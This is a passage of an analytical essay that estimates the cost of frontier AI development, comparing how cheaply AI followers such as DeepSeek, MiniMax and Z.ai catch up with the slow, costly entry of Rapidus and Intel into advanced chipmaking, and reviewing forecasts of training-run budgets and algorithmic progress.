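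V3 was also cheap compared with other models' final runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, on better chips and performed no better. Part of the saving came from a more efficient method that DeepSeek had found, so it was not simply copying. V3's architecture uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text.

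DeepSeek was a private company, so no prospectus showed what the rest of its research cost. Renting 2,048 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $36 million. If final runs took the same share of research compute as at MiniMax or Z.ai, a $5.6 million run would imply $25 million to $45 million for all research compute. Both figures are illustrative, and DeepSeek's real budget may have been much larger, since it was also developing other models. Its chief executive said that bans on shipments of advanced chips held the company back and that money had never been a problem.

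Similar figures have appeared since. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a cost of $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1. This figure covers three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips and is less than 0.4 per cent of the research compute spending reported in MiniMax's prospectus.

### How AI know-how reaches followers

V3 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters. On the tests that DeepSeek ran and chose to report, it performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. V3 was probably further behind OpenAI's best system, because OpenAI had begun to release new reasoning models by then. The seven-month lag is between two particular models in 2024, so it isn't a measure of the lag in 2026.

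Some later entrants train their models on the answers of leading models, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot, two other Chinese developers. Anthropic competes with MiniMax, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved MiniMax's models. The evidence that Z.ai distilled Claude is weaker. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web.

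A follower that uses distillation, which means training its model on a leader's outputs, pays only for those outputs and the training. Its spending therefore understates what it would cost to develop the same abilities independently, as the leader did. The leader can also block the follower's access or keep its best model private, so distillation may not remain a cheap way to catch up.

Published ideas are hard to withdraw. DeepSeek described its methods in detail, so the leaders could learn from a follower too. A new developer can use published methods without owning a data centre. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, MiniMax has no training clusters of its own and rents its compute.

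### Yield and learning by doing

Know-how is harder to transfer in chipmaking than in AI. A customer can train another model on Claude's answers, but someone who buys a chip from TSMC learns almost nothing about the thousands of steps that produced it. Even with the same machines, a rival has to find settings that work in its own plant.

Engineers measure progress by yield. If fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, the yield is

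$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where $D$ is the number of fatal defects per unit of area and $A$ is the area of the chip. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, so the same process gives large chips a lower yield.

TSMC's 2-nanometre process shows how long improvement takes. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) collected yields that TSMC had reported for a test chip made of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors:

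| Date | Yield of the test chip | Fatal defects per test chip | Yield of a chip ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | over 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| April 2024 | over 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| May 2025 | over 90% | 0.11 | 35% |

The last two columns come from the formula, using exactly 50, 80 and 90 per cent. Real designs include spare sections that can replace faulty ones, so large chips do better than the figures in the last column. TSMC still spent more than two years on these improvements before volume production, despite starting with decades of experience.

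A company gets better at making something by making it, which economists call learning by doing. Each batch of wafers shows engineers where defects occur, so engineers at a plant with many orders learn faster than those at a plant with few. Revenue from the orders also helps pay for this learning. It is harder for a newcomer, because customers want good yields before they order, and the newcomer needs orders to improve its yields.

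### Rapidus

Eight Japanese companies set up Rapidus in August 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips. Together they put in only ¥7.3 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gearing Up for Mass Production of Next-Generation Chips* (2024). At the time, Japanese chipmakers could make general-purpose chips no more advanced than the 40-nanometre generation, so Rapidus was trying to skip several generations.

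The Japanese government has provided most of Rapidus's funding. In *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定*, Japan's industry ministry, METI, lists yearly limits on support that add up to ¥2,354 billion for fiscal years 2022 to 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026) gives a total of up to ¥2,454 billion. Argus Media reports that the government bought ¥100 billion of shares, which matches the difference. At about ¥156 to the dollar, the larger total is almost $16 billion. Both totals are limits on support, so Rapidus may have spent less.

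Rapidus's money has bought it access to equipment, technology and training. Jacobs reports in *Japan wants back into the chip race* that Rapidus installed an extreme-ultraviolet scanner from ASML, the first in Japan for making advanced processors. IBM supplied its 2-nanometre technology, and Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to IBM's American facilities for training, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Rapidus’ 2nm Chip Mass Production ‘Progressing as Expected’* (2025).

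Rapidus produced working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025, three months after its pilot line opened. But a working transistor is much easier to make than a working circuit. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that Rapidus had missed a summer deadline to demonstrate working SRAM and was struggling with contamination in its clean room. The report relied on unnamed sources and didn't specify whether single memory cells or larger blocks had failed.

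On 3 December 2026 Rapidus delayed production of its more demanding chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, though it still plans to start making others in the year ending March 2028, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. The company says advances in AI have led potential customers to ask for more. The delayed AI chips would probably have brought the largest orders, according to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, as cited in ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026).

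If Rapidus keeps to its new plan, it will start 2-nanometre production about two years after TSMC for its simpler chips and at least two years and four months after TSMC for its AI chips.

Rapidus also expects to pay more for each unit of capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors* puts the investment needed to reach about 25,000 wafer starts per month at ¥4 trillion, or roughly $26 billion. That is about $1 million per monthly wafer start, compared with the $560,000 implied by IBS's estimate for a 2-nanometre plant (calculated). The comparison is uneven, because Rapidus's total probably includes process development and a smaller plant costs more per wafer, but a late entrant has to meet those expenses.

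### Intel's contract business

Intel has made advanced processors for decades, but it is a late entrant to TSMC's business of making chips for other companies and is trying to win outside customers for its factories. Its latest process in production, 18A, reached high volume in Arizona and Oregon by the end of 2025.

Intel spent $14.6 billion on plants and equipment in 2025. It spent another $13.8 billion on research and development, which also includes designing its own chips. It plans to spend about $20 billion on plants and equipment in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, according to *Intel-Aktie verliert ein Drittel an Wert* (2026). The 2026 plan is about a third of TSMC's budget for the year.

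The factory division, Intel Foundry, is still losing money. It lost $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.1 billion in the second (Lapedus, 2026, *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*). The loss fell to $1.85 billion in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to about $6.4 billion. *米Intel決算、21％増収も10〜12月期見通し届かず PC低迷で時間外株価は一時21％安* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that better yields and faster production had lowered the cost of each wafer, an example of learning by doing.

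Intel has an advantage over Rapidus because it can keep its factories busy with its own processors while it gains manufacturing experience. Outside customers have been slower to come. In the third quarter, Intel (2026) reported $6.7 billion of foundry revenue and subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions. If all of those were foundry sales, outside customers contributed about $0.4 billion, or 6 per cent. The size of the loss therefore depends partly on the prices that one part of Intel charges another.

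Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, expects to announce several new customers within two quarters, according to DonanımHaber's *Intel hisseleri çakıldı, zayıf PC pazarı beklentileri vurdu* (2026). Intel warned in January 2026 that it might pause or abandon its next manufacturing process, 14A, if it couldn't find a major outside customer. Even a company that can make advanced chips may not have enough orders to justify developing the next process.

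### What a follower's bill leaves out

Know-how spreads faster in AI than in chipmaking. Z.ai and MiniMax released competitive models while spending about $200 million a year or less on research compute. Rapidus has had far more support but has not begun commercial production after four years. AI developers rent working machines and leave the difficulty of making them to TSMC and its suppliers. The contrast would be smaller if they had to build their own chips.

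A follower's low cost is good evidence that others can reproduce a result cheaply once it exists, and it suggests that a leader will struggle to keep a technical advantage for long. It doesn't show that the leader wasted its money, because the follower based its choices on information from the leader's experiments. The sample also includes only followers that succeeded well enough to sell shares. Developers that tried to copy the leaders and failed don't publish prospectuses, so the average cost of catching up, including the failures, must be higher than the average in the sample.

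A company that wants to reproduce an existing model can reasonably base its budget on the financial accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, but the leaders' total research spending is a better starting point for a company that wants to build general-purpose AI before anyone else.

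## Estimating what general-purpose AI would need

The cost of general-purpose AI depends on what the system has to do and how many copies must run. A developer that only wants a model to pass broad tests has to pay for research and training. Automating most remote work would also require enough chips to do the work of hundreds of millions of people. Automating AI research would take far fewer copies, because each frontier developer employs only thousands of people, but those copies would need extra compute for their experiments.

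### Choosing the target

Developers have already built general-purpose AI as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, since the definition covers the model behind ChatGPT. They have not yet met the harder targets. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which looks back from 2026 at an earlier forecast, treats AGI as not yet invented. It describes AI systems as able to do most tasks that take a person seconds, and as progressing from tasks that take hours towards those that take a day. Many of a remote worker's projects take longer than that, lasting for weeks.

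AI developers claim to have automated only part of AI research. Anthropic says Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists the limitations of the evidence. Most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or compare the AI only with what people achieve in 8 or 40 hours. The tasks often resemble textbook exercises, so a system could do well on them without being able to improve a frontier developer's algorithms. Experiments that compare researchers with and without AI help would be better evidence, but it is hard to get accurate results from them.

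The choice of target can change a forecast by itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT, included 80 "superforecasters". Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that they gave a 13 per cent chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour or change the economy as profoundly. They gave only a 3.75 per cent chance to AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15 per cent in a year.

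The target also determines how many chips the finished system needs. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the computing power AI would need to do about a trillion hours of paid work a year, a tenth of the world's total. They assumed that matching one worker takes between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations per second, which they consider optimistic because it is about a thousandth of their estimate for the brain. That would require between 2 billion and 200 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Even the low figure is about a hundred times what chip designers had sold by the end of 2025, which was the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

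Replacing a frontier developer's staff would take far less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that an H100 usefully performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so replacing each worker would take between 10 and 1,000 chips. Replacing all 5,300 people at Anthropic would take 53,000 to 5.3 million H100s (calculated). OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is too wide to say whether one developer could run such a system today, and it excludes the chips needed for experiments.

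### Inferring the cost from other projects

Forecasters draw three inferences from the cost of chip factories and the size of company budgets. The first is that firms can finance an AI effort because they already finance projects of similar size. The second is that general-purpose AI is about as hard as chipmaking and should therefore take similar resources. The third is that a successful programme must be bigger than existing ones, because those have not produced general-purpose AI.

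The inference about finance is the strongest because it needs only examples of companies that have spent the money, and there are many. Amazon alone plans to invest about $220 billion in 2026. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that a single company could raise $100 billion or $1 trillion for a venture that might not work. Three years later Anthropic had commitments of $900.9 billion and had just sold about $80 billion of shares. Their doubt is still partly justified, because Anthropic had a fast-growing business to show investors, and a company with only a research plan would find it much harder to raise the same sum.

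Cost alone rules out automating a tenth of the world's work with 2023 chips, but it doesn't rule out building the first system able to do that work. A price-performance figure that Epoch AI used in 2025 implies about $45,000 for each H100 and the equipment around it. At that price, the 2 billion H100s in the low estimate for a tenth of the world's work would cost about $90 trillion, which nobody could finance. If chips in the late 2030s were 100 times as cost-effective, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed, the cost would be $900 billion, or about what the world spends on AI assets in a year (calculated).

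Difficulty is the weakest basis for estimating the cost of general-purpose AI, because no unit of difficulty applies to both chips and AI. Making leading chips was hard both in 1972, when a plant cost about $4 million, and in 2024, when one cost $25 billion. A forecaster who assumed that AI is "as hard as chipmaking" would get estimates that differ 6,000-fold depending on the year used. They would also have to choose between the cost of one plant, one company's yearly budget and the whole industry's spending.

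The contrast between Rapidus's slow, expensive start and the cheap models of Z.ai and MiniMax is another reason for doubt. Estimating what something costs evidently requires a lot of information besides how hard it is to make, such as whether the maker can rent the machines and copy the methods.

Existing programmes have not automated most remote work, so doing so with present methods would take more than developers have already spent on them. This gives only a lower limit, and the amount needed could be twice or a thousand times what they have spent.

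The lower limit is also less firm than it looks, because most of the money was spent recently. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, about 71 per cent of the total to date was spent in the latest year (calculated). Some of that paid for models that developers have not yet released. A decade of constant annual spending without success would be much better evidence that the amount was too small.

Garfinkel made a related argument in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, after OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every few months. He argued that this trend, which many people took as a sign that very capable AI was near, could equally be a sign that it was far off. Observers already knew roughly how capable AI systems were, so if those systems had used more compute than people thought, each unit of compute had contributed less. He expected progress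 to slow once companies could no longer increase compute so quickly.

*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 reply, treats capability as the product of compute and algorithm quality. If compute turns out to be larger than expected, either the algorithms are worse or the systems are more capable than people thought. The reply accepts worse algorithms as the better default explanation but argues that nobody can measure capability precisely enough to rule out more capable systems.

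So far, progress has not slowed in the way Garfinkel expected. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But nobody knows what score would correspond to automating most remote work, so the trend can't show how much more spending that automation would take.

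### A bottom-up estimate

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by starting with the cost of a training run and adding everything else a programme has to pay for:

$$\text{programme cost} = \sum_{g} \left( \frac{F_g}{s_g} + L_g \right)$$

$F_g$ is the cost of all the final runs for one generation of models, $s_g$ is their share of research compute and $L_g$ is the cost of staff. The sum covers every generation up to the one that reaches the target. If a generation takes a year, each year's research appears once, even if it also helps later models.

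A $1 billion training run is a convenient starting point because it is close to the present scale. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. The hardware and energy for GPT-4's run cost about $40 million, which would put the most expensive run at about $400 million.

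*My picture of the present in AI*, an internet forum discussion, contains a rough guess based on cluster size. About 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations, which the contributor thinks is reasonable for Anthropic's Mythos model. Renting those chips at $2 an hour each would cost almost $900 million (calculated). The two figures are compatible, since renting at public prices costs about twice as much as owning.

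Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's. At those shares, $1 billion of final runs implies:

$$\frac{1}{0.096} \approx 10.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{0.226} \approx 4.4$$

The programme would therefore spend $10.4 billion on research compute if it resembled OpenAI's in 2024, and $4.4 billion if it resembled MiniMax's. OpenAI's share is the better guide for a company trying to reach the target first.

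The table's staff costs are based on Anthropic's accounts, in which staff made up 21 per cent of the combined cost of staff and compute. All costs in the table then grow 3.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for training costs. Anthropic's staff costs also grew 3.5-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so keeping the staff share constant is reasonable for now.

| Year | Final runs | Research compute at a 9.6% share | Research compute at a 22.6% share | Research compute and staff |
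|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1.0 billion | $10.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $5.6 billion to $13.2 billion |
| Second | $3.5 billion | $36 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion to $46 billion |
| Third | $12 billion | $128 billion | $54 billion | $69 billion to $162 billion |
| Fourth | $43 billion | $447 billion | $190 billion | $240 billion to $565 billion |
| All four | $60 billion | $621 billion | $264 billion | $334 billion to $786 billion |

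Every figure in the table is an illustrative calculation. Three years of growth multiply the first year's figures by $3.5^3$, or about 43, and the fourth year accounts for almost three-quarters of the total.

The first year's cost matches what a leading developer already spends: in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at a rate of about $12 billion a year on research compute and internal use of Claude. The second year's cost is also close to current plans, since OpenAI's plan for 2026 could include $25 billion to $37 billion of research compute, depending on how much compute goes to serving. In the third year, the leader's $128 billion would exceed the average of $117 billion a year that Anthropic has committed to pay between late 2027 and the end of 2030, which covers serving as well as research.

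The fourth year would strain even the largest companies. Its $190 billion to $447 billion of research compute would need 22 to 53 gigawatts of data centres, at Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. Building them would cost roughly $0.8 trillion to $2.5 trillion at the earlier prices of $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. By comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026.

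The growth rate affects the estimate more than any other assumption. Poleg's tenfold increase since GPT-4 took a little over three years, so the cost of the most expensive run only about doubled each year. At that rate, the fourth year's research compute would cost $35 billion to $83 billion, less than a fifth of the amount in the table. A careful forecast would give results for both this rate and Epoch AI's 3.5-fold annual rate, which may be a better guide to the leading models in general. The record for a single run depends on a few models whose developers published little.

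The table shows the cost of continuing the programme for a given number of generations, not the year it would succeed. A forecaster who thinks the next generation will automate AI research can stop at the second row, while one who expects to need a training run forty times today's size has to count the cost of all four.

### Forecasts of the largest single run

Several forecasters have tried to estimate the most that anyone would spend, then asked whether that would buy enough compute. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold a year. The price of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, had cost about $10 million, including preliminary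 experiments.

Carey then set two ceilings. Amazon and Google each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, so he took that as the most a company could spend on one experiment. For the American government he used 1 per cent of national output, or $200 billion. If an experiment costs $C_0$ now and the ceiling is $C_{max}$, the time left is

$$t = T_{10} \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{C_{max}}{C_0}\right)$$

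where $T_{10}$ is the time in which the cost rises tenfold. A company would reach its ceiling after 3.7 to 4.6 years and the government after 4.9 to 6.0. Counting from July 2018, that meant 2022 or early 2023 for companies and no later than mid-2024 for the government.

Spending on a single run stayed far below both ceilings. GPT-4's final run cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, and a $400 million run in 2026 would be a fiftieth of Carey's limit for a company. Carey had said the trend could end before reaching either ceiling. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, written almost three years after OpenAI's analysis, found that growth had fallen behind the trend by about the time OpenAI published the analysis.

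His ceiling would have been far too low as a limit on a company's total spending, though he never proposed it as one. Amazon's 2026 investment plan exceeds the $200 billion he thought the American government could devote to an experiment. Companies spent the money on many data centres for many purposes, while the largest training run used a small part of them for a few months.

The $200 billion ceiling is also based on a questionable reading of the Manhattan Project. Carey's source divided three years of the project's costs by one year's national output to get nearly 1 per cent. Epoch AI puts peak spending in any one year at 0.4 per cent of output, which is the right figure to use for a yearly ceiling.

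Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used a similar ceiling in a much more detailed model. Epoch AI describes her framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck. She estimated how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, mostly by analogy with brains and evolution, and then estimated when a developer could afford them. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, with that figure doubling every two years at first. Growth would then slow until the run cost 1 per cent of the largest economy's output, and from then on the cost would rise only as fast as the economy.

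Cotra's $1 billion estimate for 2025 was too high. If the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost $400 million, she overestimated by a factor of at least 2.5. Her conservative figure of $300 million was closer. The superforecasters in the XPT, who had two more years of data, expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but GPT-4 had already cost more than that in 2023. They also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years up to 2050. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending was the largest reason for the change.

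No training run has yet reached Cotra's upper limit of one per cent of American output, or about $305 billion. If the cost of a run started at $1 billion in 2025 and doubled every two years, it would reach the limit in about 2041. If it started at $1 billion in 2026 and grew 3.5-fold a year, it would do so in about 2031 (both dates calculated).

A single $305 billion run would also need a much larger programme around it. At the final-run shares in the bottom-up estimate, research compute would cost $1.3 trillion to $3.2 trillion that year, or 4 to 10 per cent of American output. If the whole programme has to cost no more than 1 per cent of output, the final run can cost only $29 billion to $69 billion. The table's $43 billion run falls near the middle of that range. Anyone setting a spending ceiling therefore has to specify whether it applies to the final run or the whole programme.

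### Forecasts of the industry's total

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked whether the whole industry, rather than one developer for its own run, could get enough chips and electricity. They thought developers might need anywhere from under 100,000 silicon wafers to more than a billion, and divided that range into seven equally likely outcomes. They put the chance of making enough wafers at 99 per cent for the lowest outcome and 2 per cent for the highest, with an average of 51 per cent across all seven. After accounting for the power stations needed, they estimated a 46 per cent chance of having enough chips and power by 2043.

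That figure reflects their uncertainty about the requirement more than it reflects chip production. Ruling out the three largest outcomes in the same table gives 79 per cent (calculated). They also multiplied the result by nine other probabilities, including a 60 per cent chance of cheap and capable robots, to reach a 0.4 per cent chance of AI that does nearly all valuable work at human-level cost. Remote work needs no robots, and leaving out that step raises the result to 0.7 per cent.

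Chip output has since grown faster than their account of the bottlenecks suggests. They estimated that Nvidia made about a million chips a year in early 2023, measured in older A100s, and that an order of about 10 million would need new factories that take three to five years to build. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, partly because newer chips count as several H100s each.

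AI also took over capacity that had made other chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had allowed for this, putting Nvidia's share of leading wafer production at about 0.5 per cent, which left room for a hundredfold increase. The outside estimate that Nvidia now has about 20 per cent of TSMC's capacity uses a different total, but it suggests that Nvidia's share can grow at most fivefold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's warning about building new factories may therefore matter more in the next few years than it did in the last three.

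Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected far more spending. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he extrapolated the growth in training compute and argued that companies would keep paying for it because AI would bring in revenue. He thought total AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027 and that a single training cluster could cost more than $1 trillion by 2030.

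His forecast for the industry looks good so far, since Epoch AI put the world's AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year in May 2026. The trillion-dollar cluster is much further away. The largest operating site has about one gigawatt of IT power and would cost $35 billion to $47 billion at the earlier prices, so a $1 trillion cluster would cost 21 to 29 times as much. Total spending has grown on schedule partly because companies are building many sites at once to serve customers, so it is weak evidence that any one company will build a $1 trillion cluster.

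In 2022, CSET argued that high costs and a limited supply of chips would soon slow the growth of training compute. Growth did slow, from about tenfold a year before 2018 to fivefold a year since 2020. The slowdown did not prevent much larger models, because at fivefold a year the largest training runs still grow more than 600-fold in four years.

### What a national project could buy

Governments could also pool the resources of several companies. In July 2025 Epoch AI calculated how large a training run would be possible by the end of 2027 under an American "Manhattan Project" for AI. At its peak, the original project took 0.4 per cent of the country's annual output, equivalent to $122 billion today. NASA received 0.8 per cent at the peak of the Apollo programme, equivalent to $244 billion.

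The calculation takes three years of funding at the Apollo rate and sets aside 80 per cent for hardware. It then multiplies together the money, the performance each dollar buys and the length of the run:

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times 244 \times 10^9 \times 2.2 \times 10^{10} \times 8.64 \times 10^6 \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}$$

The terms in brackets account for chips that improve by 30 per cent a year. The remaining terms are, in order, the yearly budget in dollars, the operations per second that a dollar buys, the number of seconds in 100 days, 40 per cent utilisation and a doubling of speed from less precise arithmetic. The result would be half as large at the Manhattan Project's rate of spending.

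Epoch AI checked this by projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers, which came to about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations. Its final estimate was $2 \times 10^{29}$, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. Power plants for the 7.4-gigawatt site would cost about $8 billion, a small part of the total.

The cost of a national project no longer looks exceptional. At $244 billion a year for three years, it would total $732 billion, which is what the four largest investors plan to spend in 2026 alone. The project would differ from their spending mainly by putting the chips under one organisation. Epoch AI estimates that this alone would multiply the compute available to the largest project four- or fivefold and bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

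The largest training runs of 2026 are still about 200 times smaller than Epoch AI's figure, if the forum's guess of about $10^{27}$ operations is right. If they grow fivefold a year, they would reach it in about 3.3 years, around late 2029. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that a national project would save about two years.

Time could be a tighter limit than money. Derisking runs take time, which Epoch AI thinks may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected. A project that scaled up several hundredfold in two years would have to skip or rush some of those tests. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project, but it could also cut off the project's supply of chips.

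### Can money buy missing ideas?

All these estimates assume that larger versions of present methods would eventually work. Critics object that general-purpose AI may need an idea that nobody has had, in which case spending more on larger models would not be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this criticism of Cotra's report. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected a change of method that her measure of gradual improvement could not capture, much as nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 by improving what existed.

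Carey's comparison with the human brain gives the objection some support. He calculated the compute needed to simulate a brain for the 18 years of childhood. The median estimate is about $6 \times 10^{26}$ operations (calculated from his figures). If the largest runs of 2026 used $10^{27}$, they exceeded that estimate without producing a system that can learn everything an 18-year-old can.

But the estimates behind that median range from about $2 \times 10^{22}$ to $6 \times 10^{33}$ operations, so the true requirement could still be far above today's runs. AI systems may also need more practice than people do. Carey noted that AlphaGo Zero played the equivalent of about 300 years of Go before it surpassed the version that beat a human champion. Simulating a brain for 300 years would raise the median to about $10^{28}$ operations, which no known run has reached. His comparison also assumes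 an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, which nobody has.

*On AI and Compute* used a lower estimate of the brain's computing power and calculated that 18 years of it would come to about $10^{25}$ operations. It predicted in 2019 that developers would reach this level within five years and then have to wait for better algorithms. GPT-4's training used $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations, passing this level within the predicted five years.

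The best reply is that developers already use most of their research compute for work other than final runs, including the search for new ideas. A larger budget pays for more researchers and lets them test more possibilities. The record since 2020 also supports this reply. As Astral Codex Ten argues, progress has mostly followed predictable trends. The biggest surprise came in 2024 with models that use more compute on each answer, which developers discovered while working on the existing approach.

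Neither side can show how likely present methods are to succeed, so a forecaster should estimate the cost assuming they work and state the chance of success separately. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60 per cent chance that someone would invent suitable algorithms by 2043 and, if that happened, a 40 per cent chance that someone would find a way for the systems to learn faster than people. The combined chance is 24 per cent, before accounting for money or chips. Someone who agreed with them would treat the table's $334 billion to $786 billion as the cost of an attempt that will probably fail.

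### How fast better algorithms lower the cost

Algorithms keep improving, so developers need fewer operations to train an equally good model. This leads to the opposite objection, that cost estimates are too high. The rate of improvement matters to Cotra's forecast, in which she expected the operations needed for a fixed result to halve every 2 to 3.5 years. Astral Codex Ten cites a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data and found that algorithms had improved threefold a year, compared with the 1.3-fold that Cotra's model had assumed.

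Crox found that Cotra had been roughly right about spending and the price of compute. But compute and algorithms together had improved 10.7-fold a year, counting growth in the length of training runs, while her model implied 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230 (calculated). When Crox put the observed rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of her model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

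Published rates differ widely. The last column of the table shows how each would change the price of the fourth year's $43 billion run if a developer waited three years to train an equally capable model and chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49 per cent a year.

| Source of the rate | Time for the requirement to halve | Yearly improvement | Price after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's slowest assumption, 2020 | 3.5 years | 1.2-fold | $7.2 billion |
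| Cotra's fastest assumption, 2020 | 2 years | 1.4-fold | $4.6 billion |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 1.6 years | 1.5-fold | $3.5 billion |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold | $2.7 billion |
| Epoch AI, December 2022 | 9 months | 2.5-fold | $0.8 billion |
| Epoch AI's rate in Crox's review, 2025 | about 8 months | 3.0-fold | $0.5 billion |

The first three rates are forecasts, and the others are estimates from past data. Most of the yearly improvements are converted from the halving times, and all the prices are calculated. For current language models, threefold a year is the most relevant estimate. The older measurements come from narrower tasks. Cotra relied mainly on Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's measurement of how much less compute later models needed to match a 2012 image classifier. Later research found that the apparent rate can differ tenfold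 between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

If better algorithms cut the number of operations needed threefold a year, a training run that only the largest companies could afford today would be within reach of a well-funded start-up in three years. This is a strong objection to any estimate that treats the number of operations as fixed. It is a weaker objection to the estimate for a whole programme, because developers have to pay for the research that produces the better algorithms. Developers have also used the savings to train more capable models instead of spending less, and training costs rose 3.5-fold a year even while algorithms improved.

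A developer that waits for cheaper methods also depends on other companies to discover them. If every leading developer waited, the threefold improvement would probably slow, since it happened while they were all spending heavily on experiments. A forecaster can therefore use the rates in the table to lower the estimated cost of the final run, but has to keep the cost of the research in the total.
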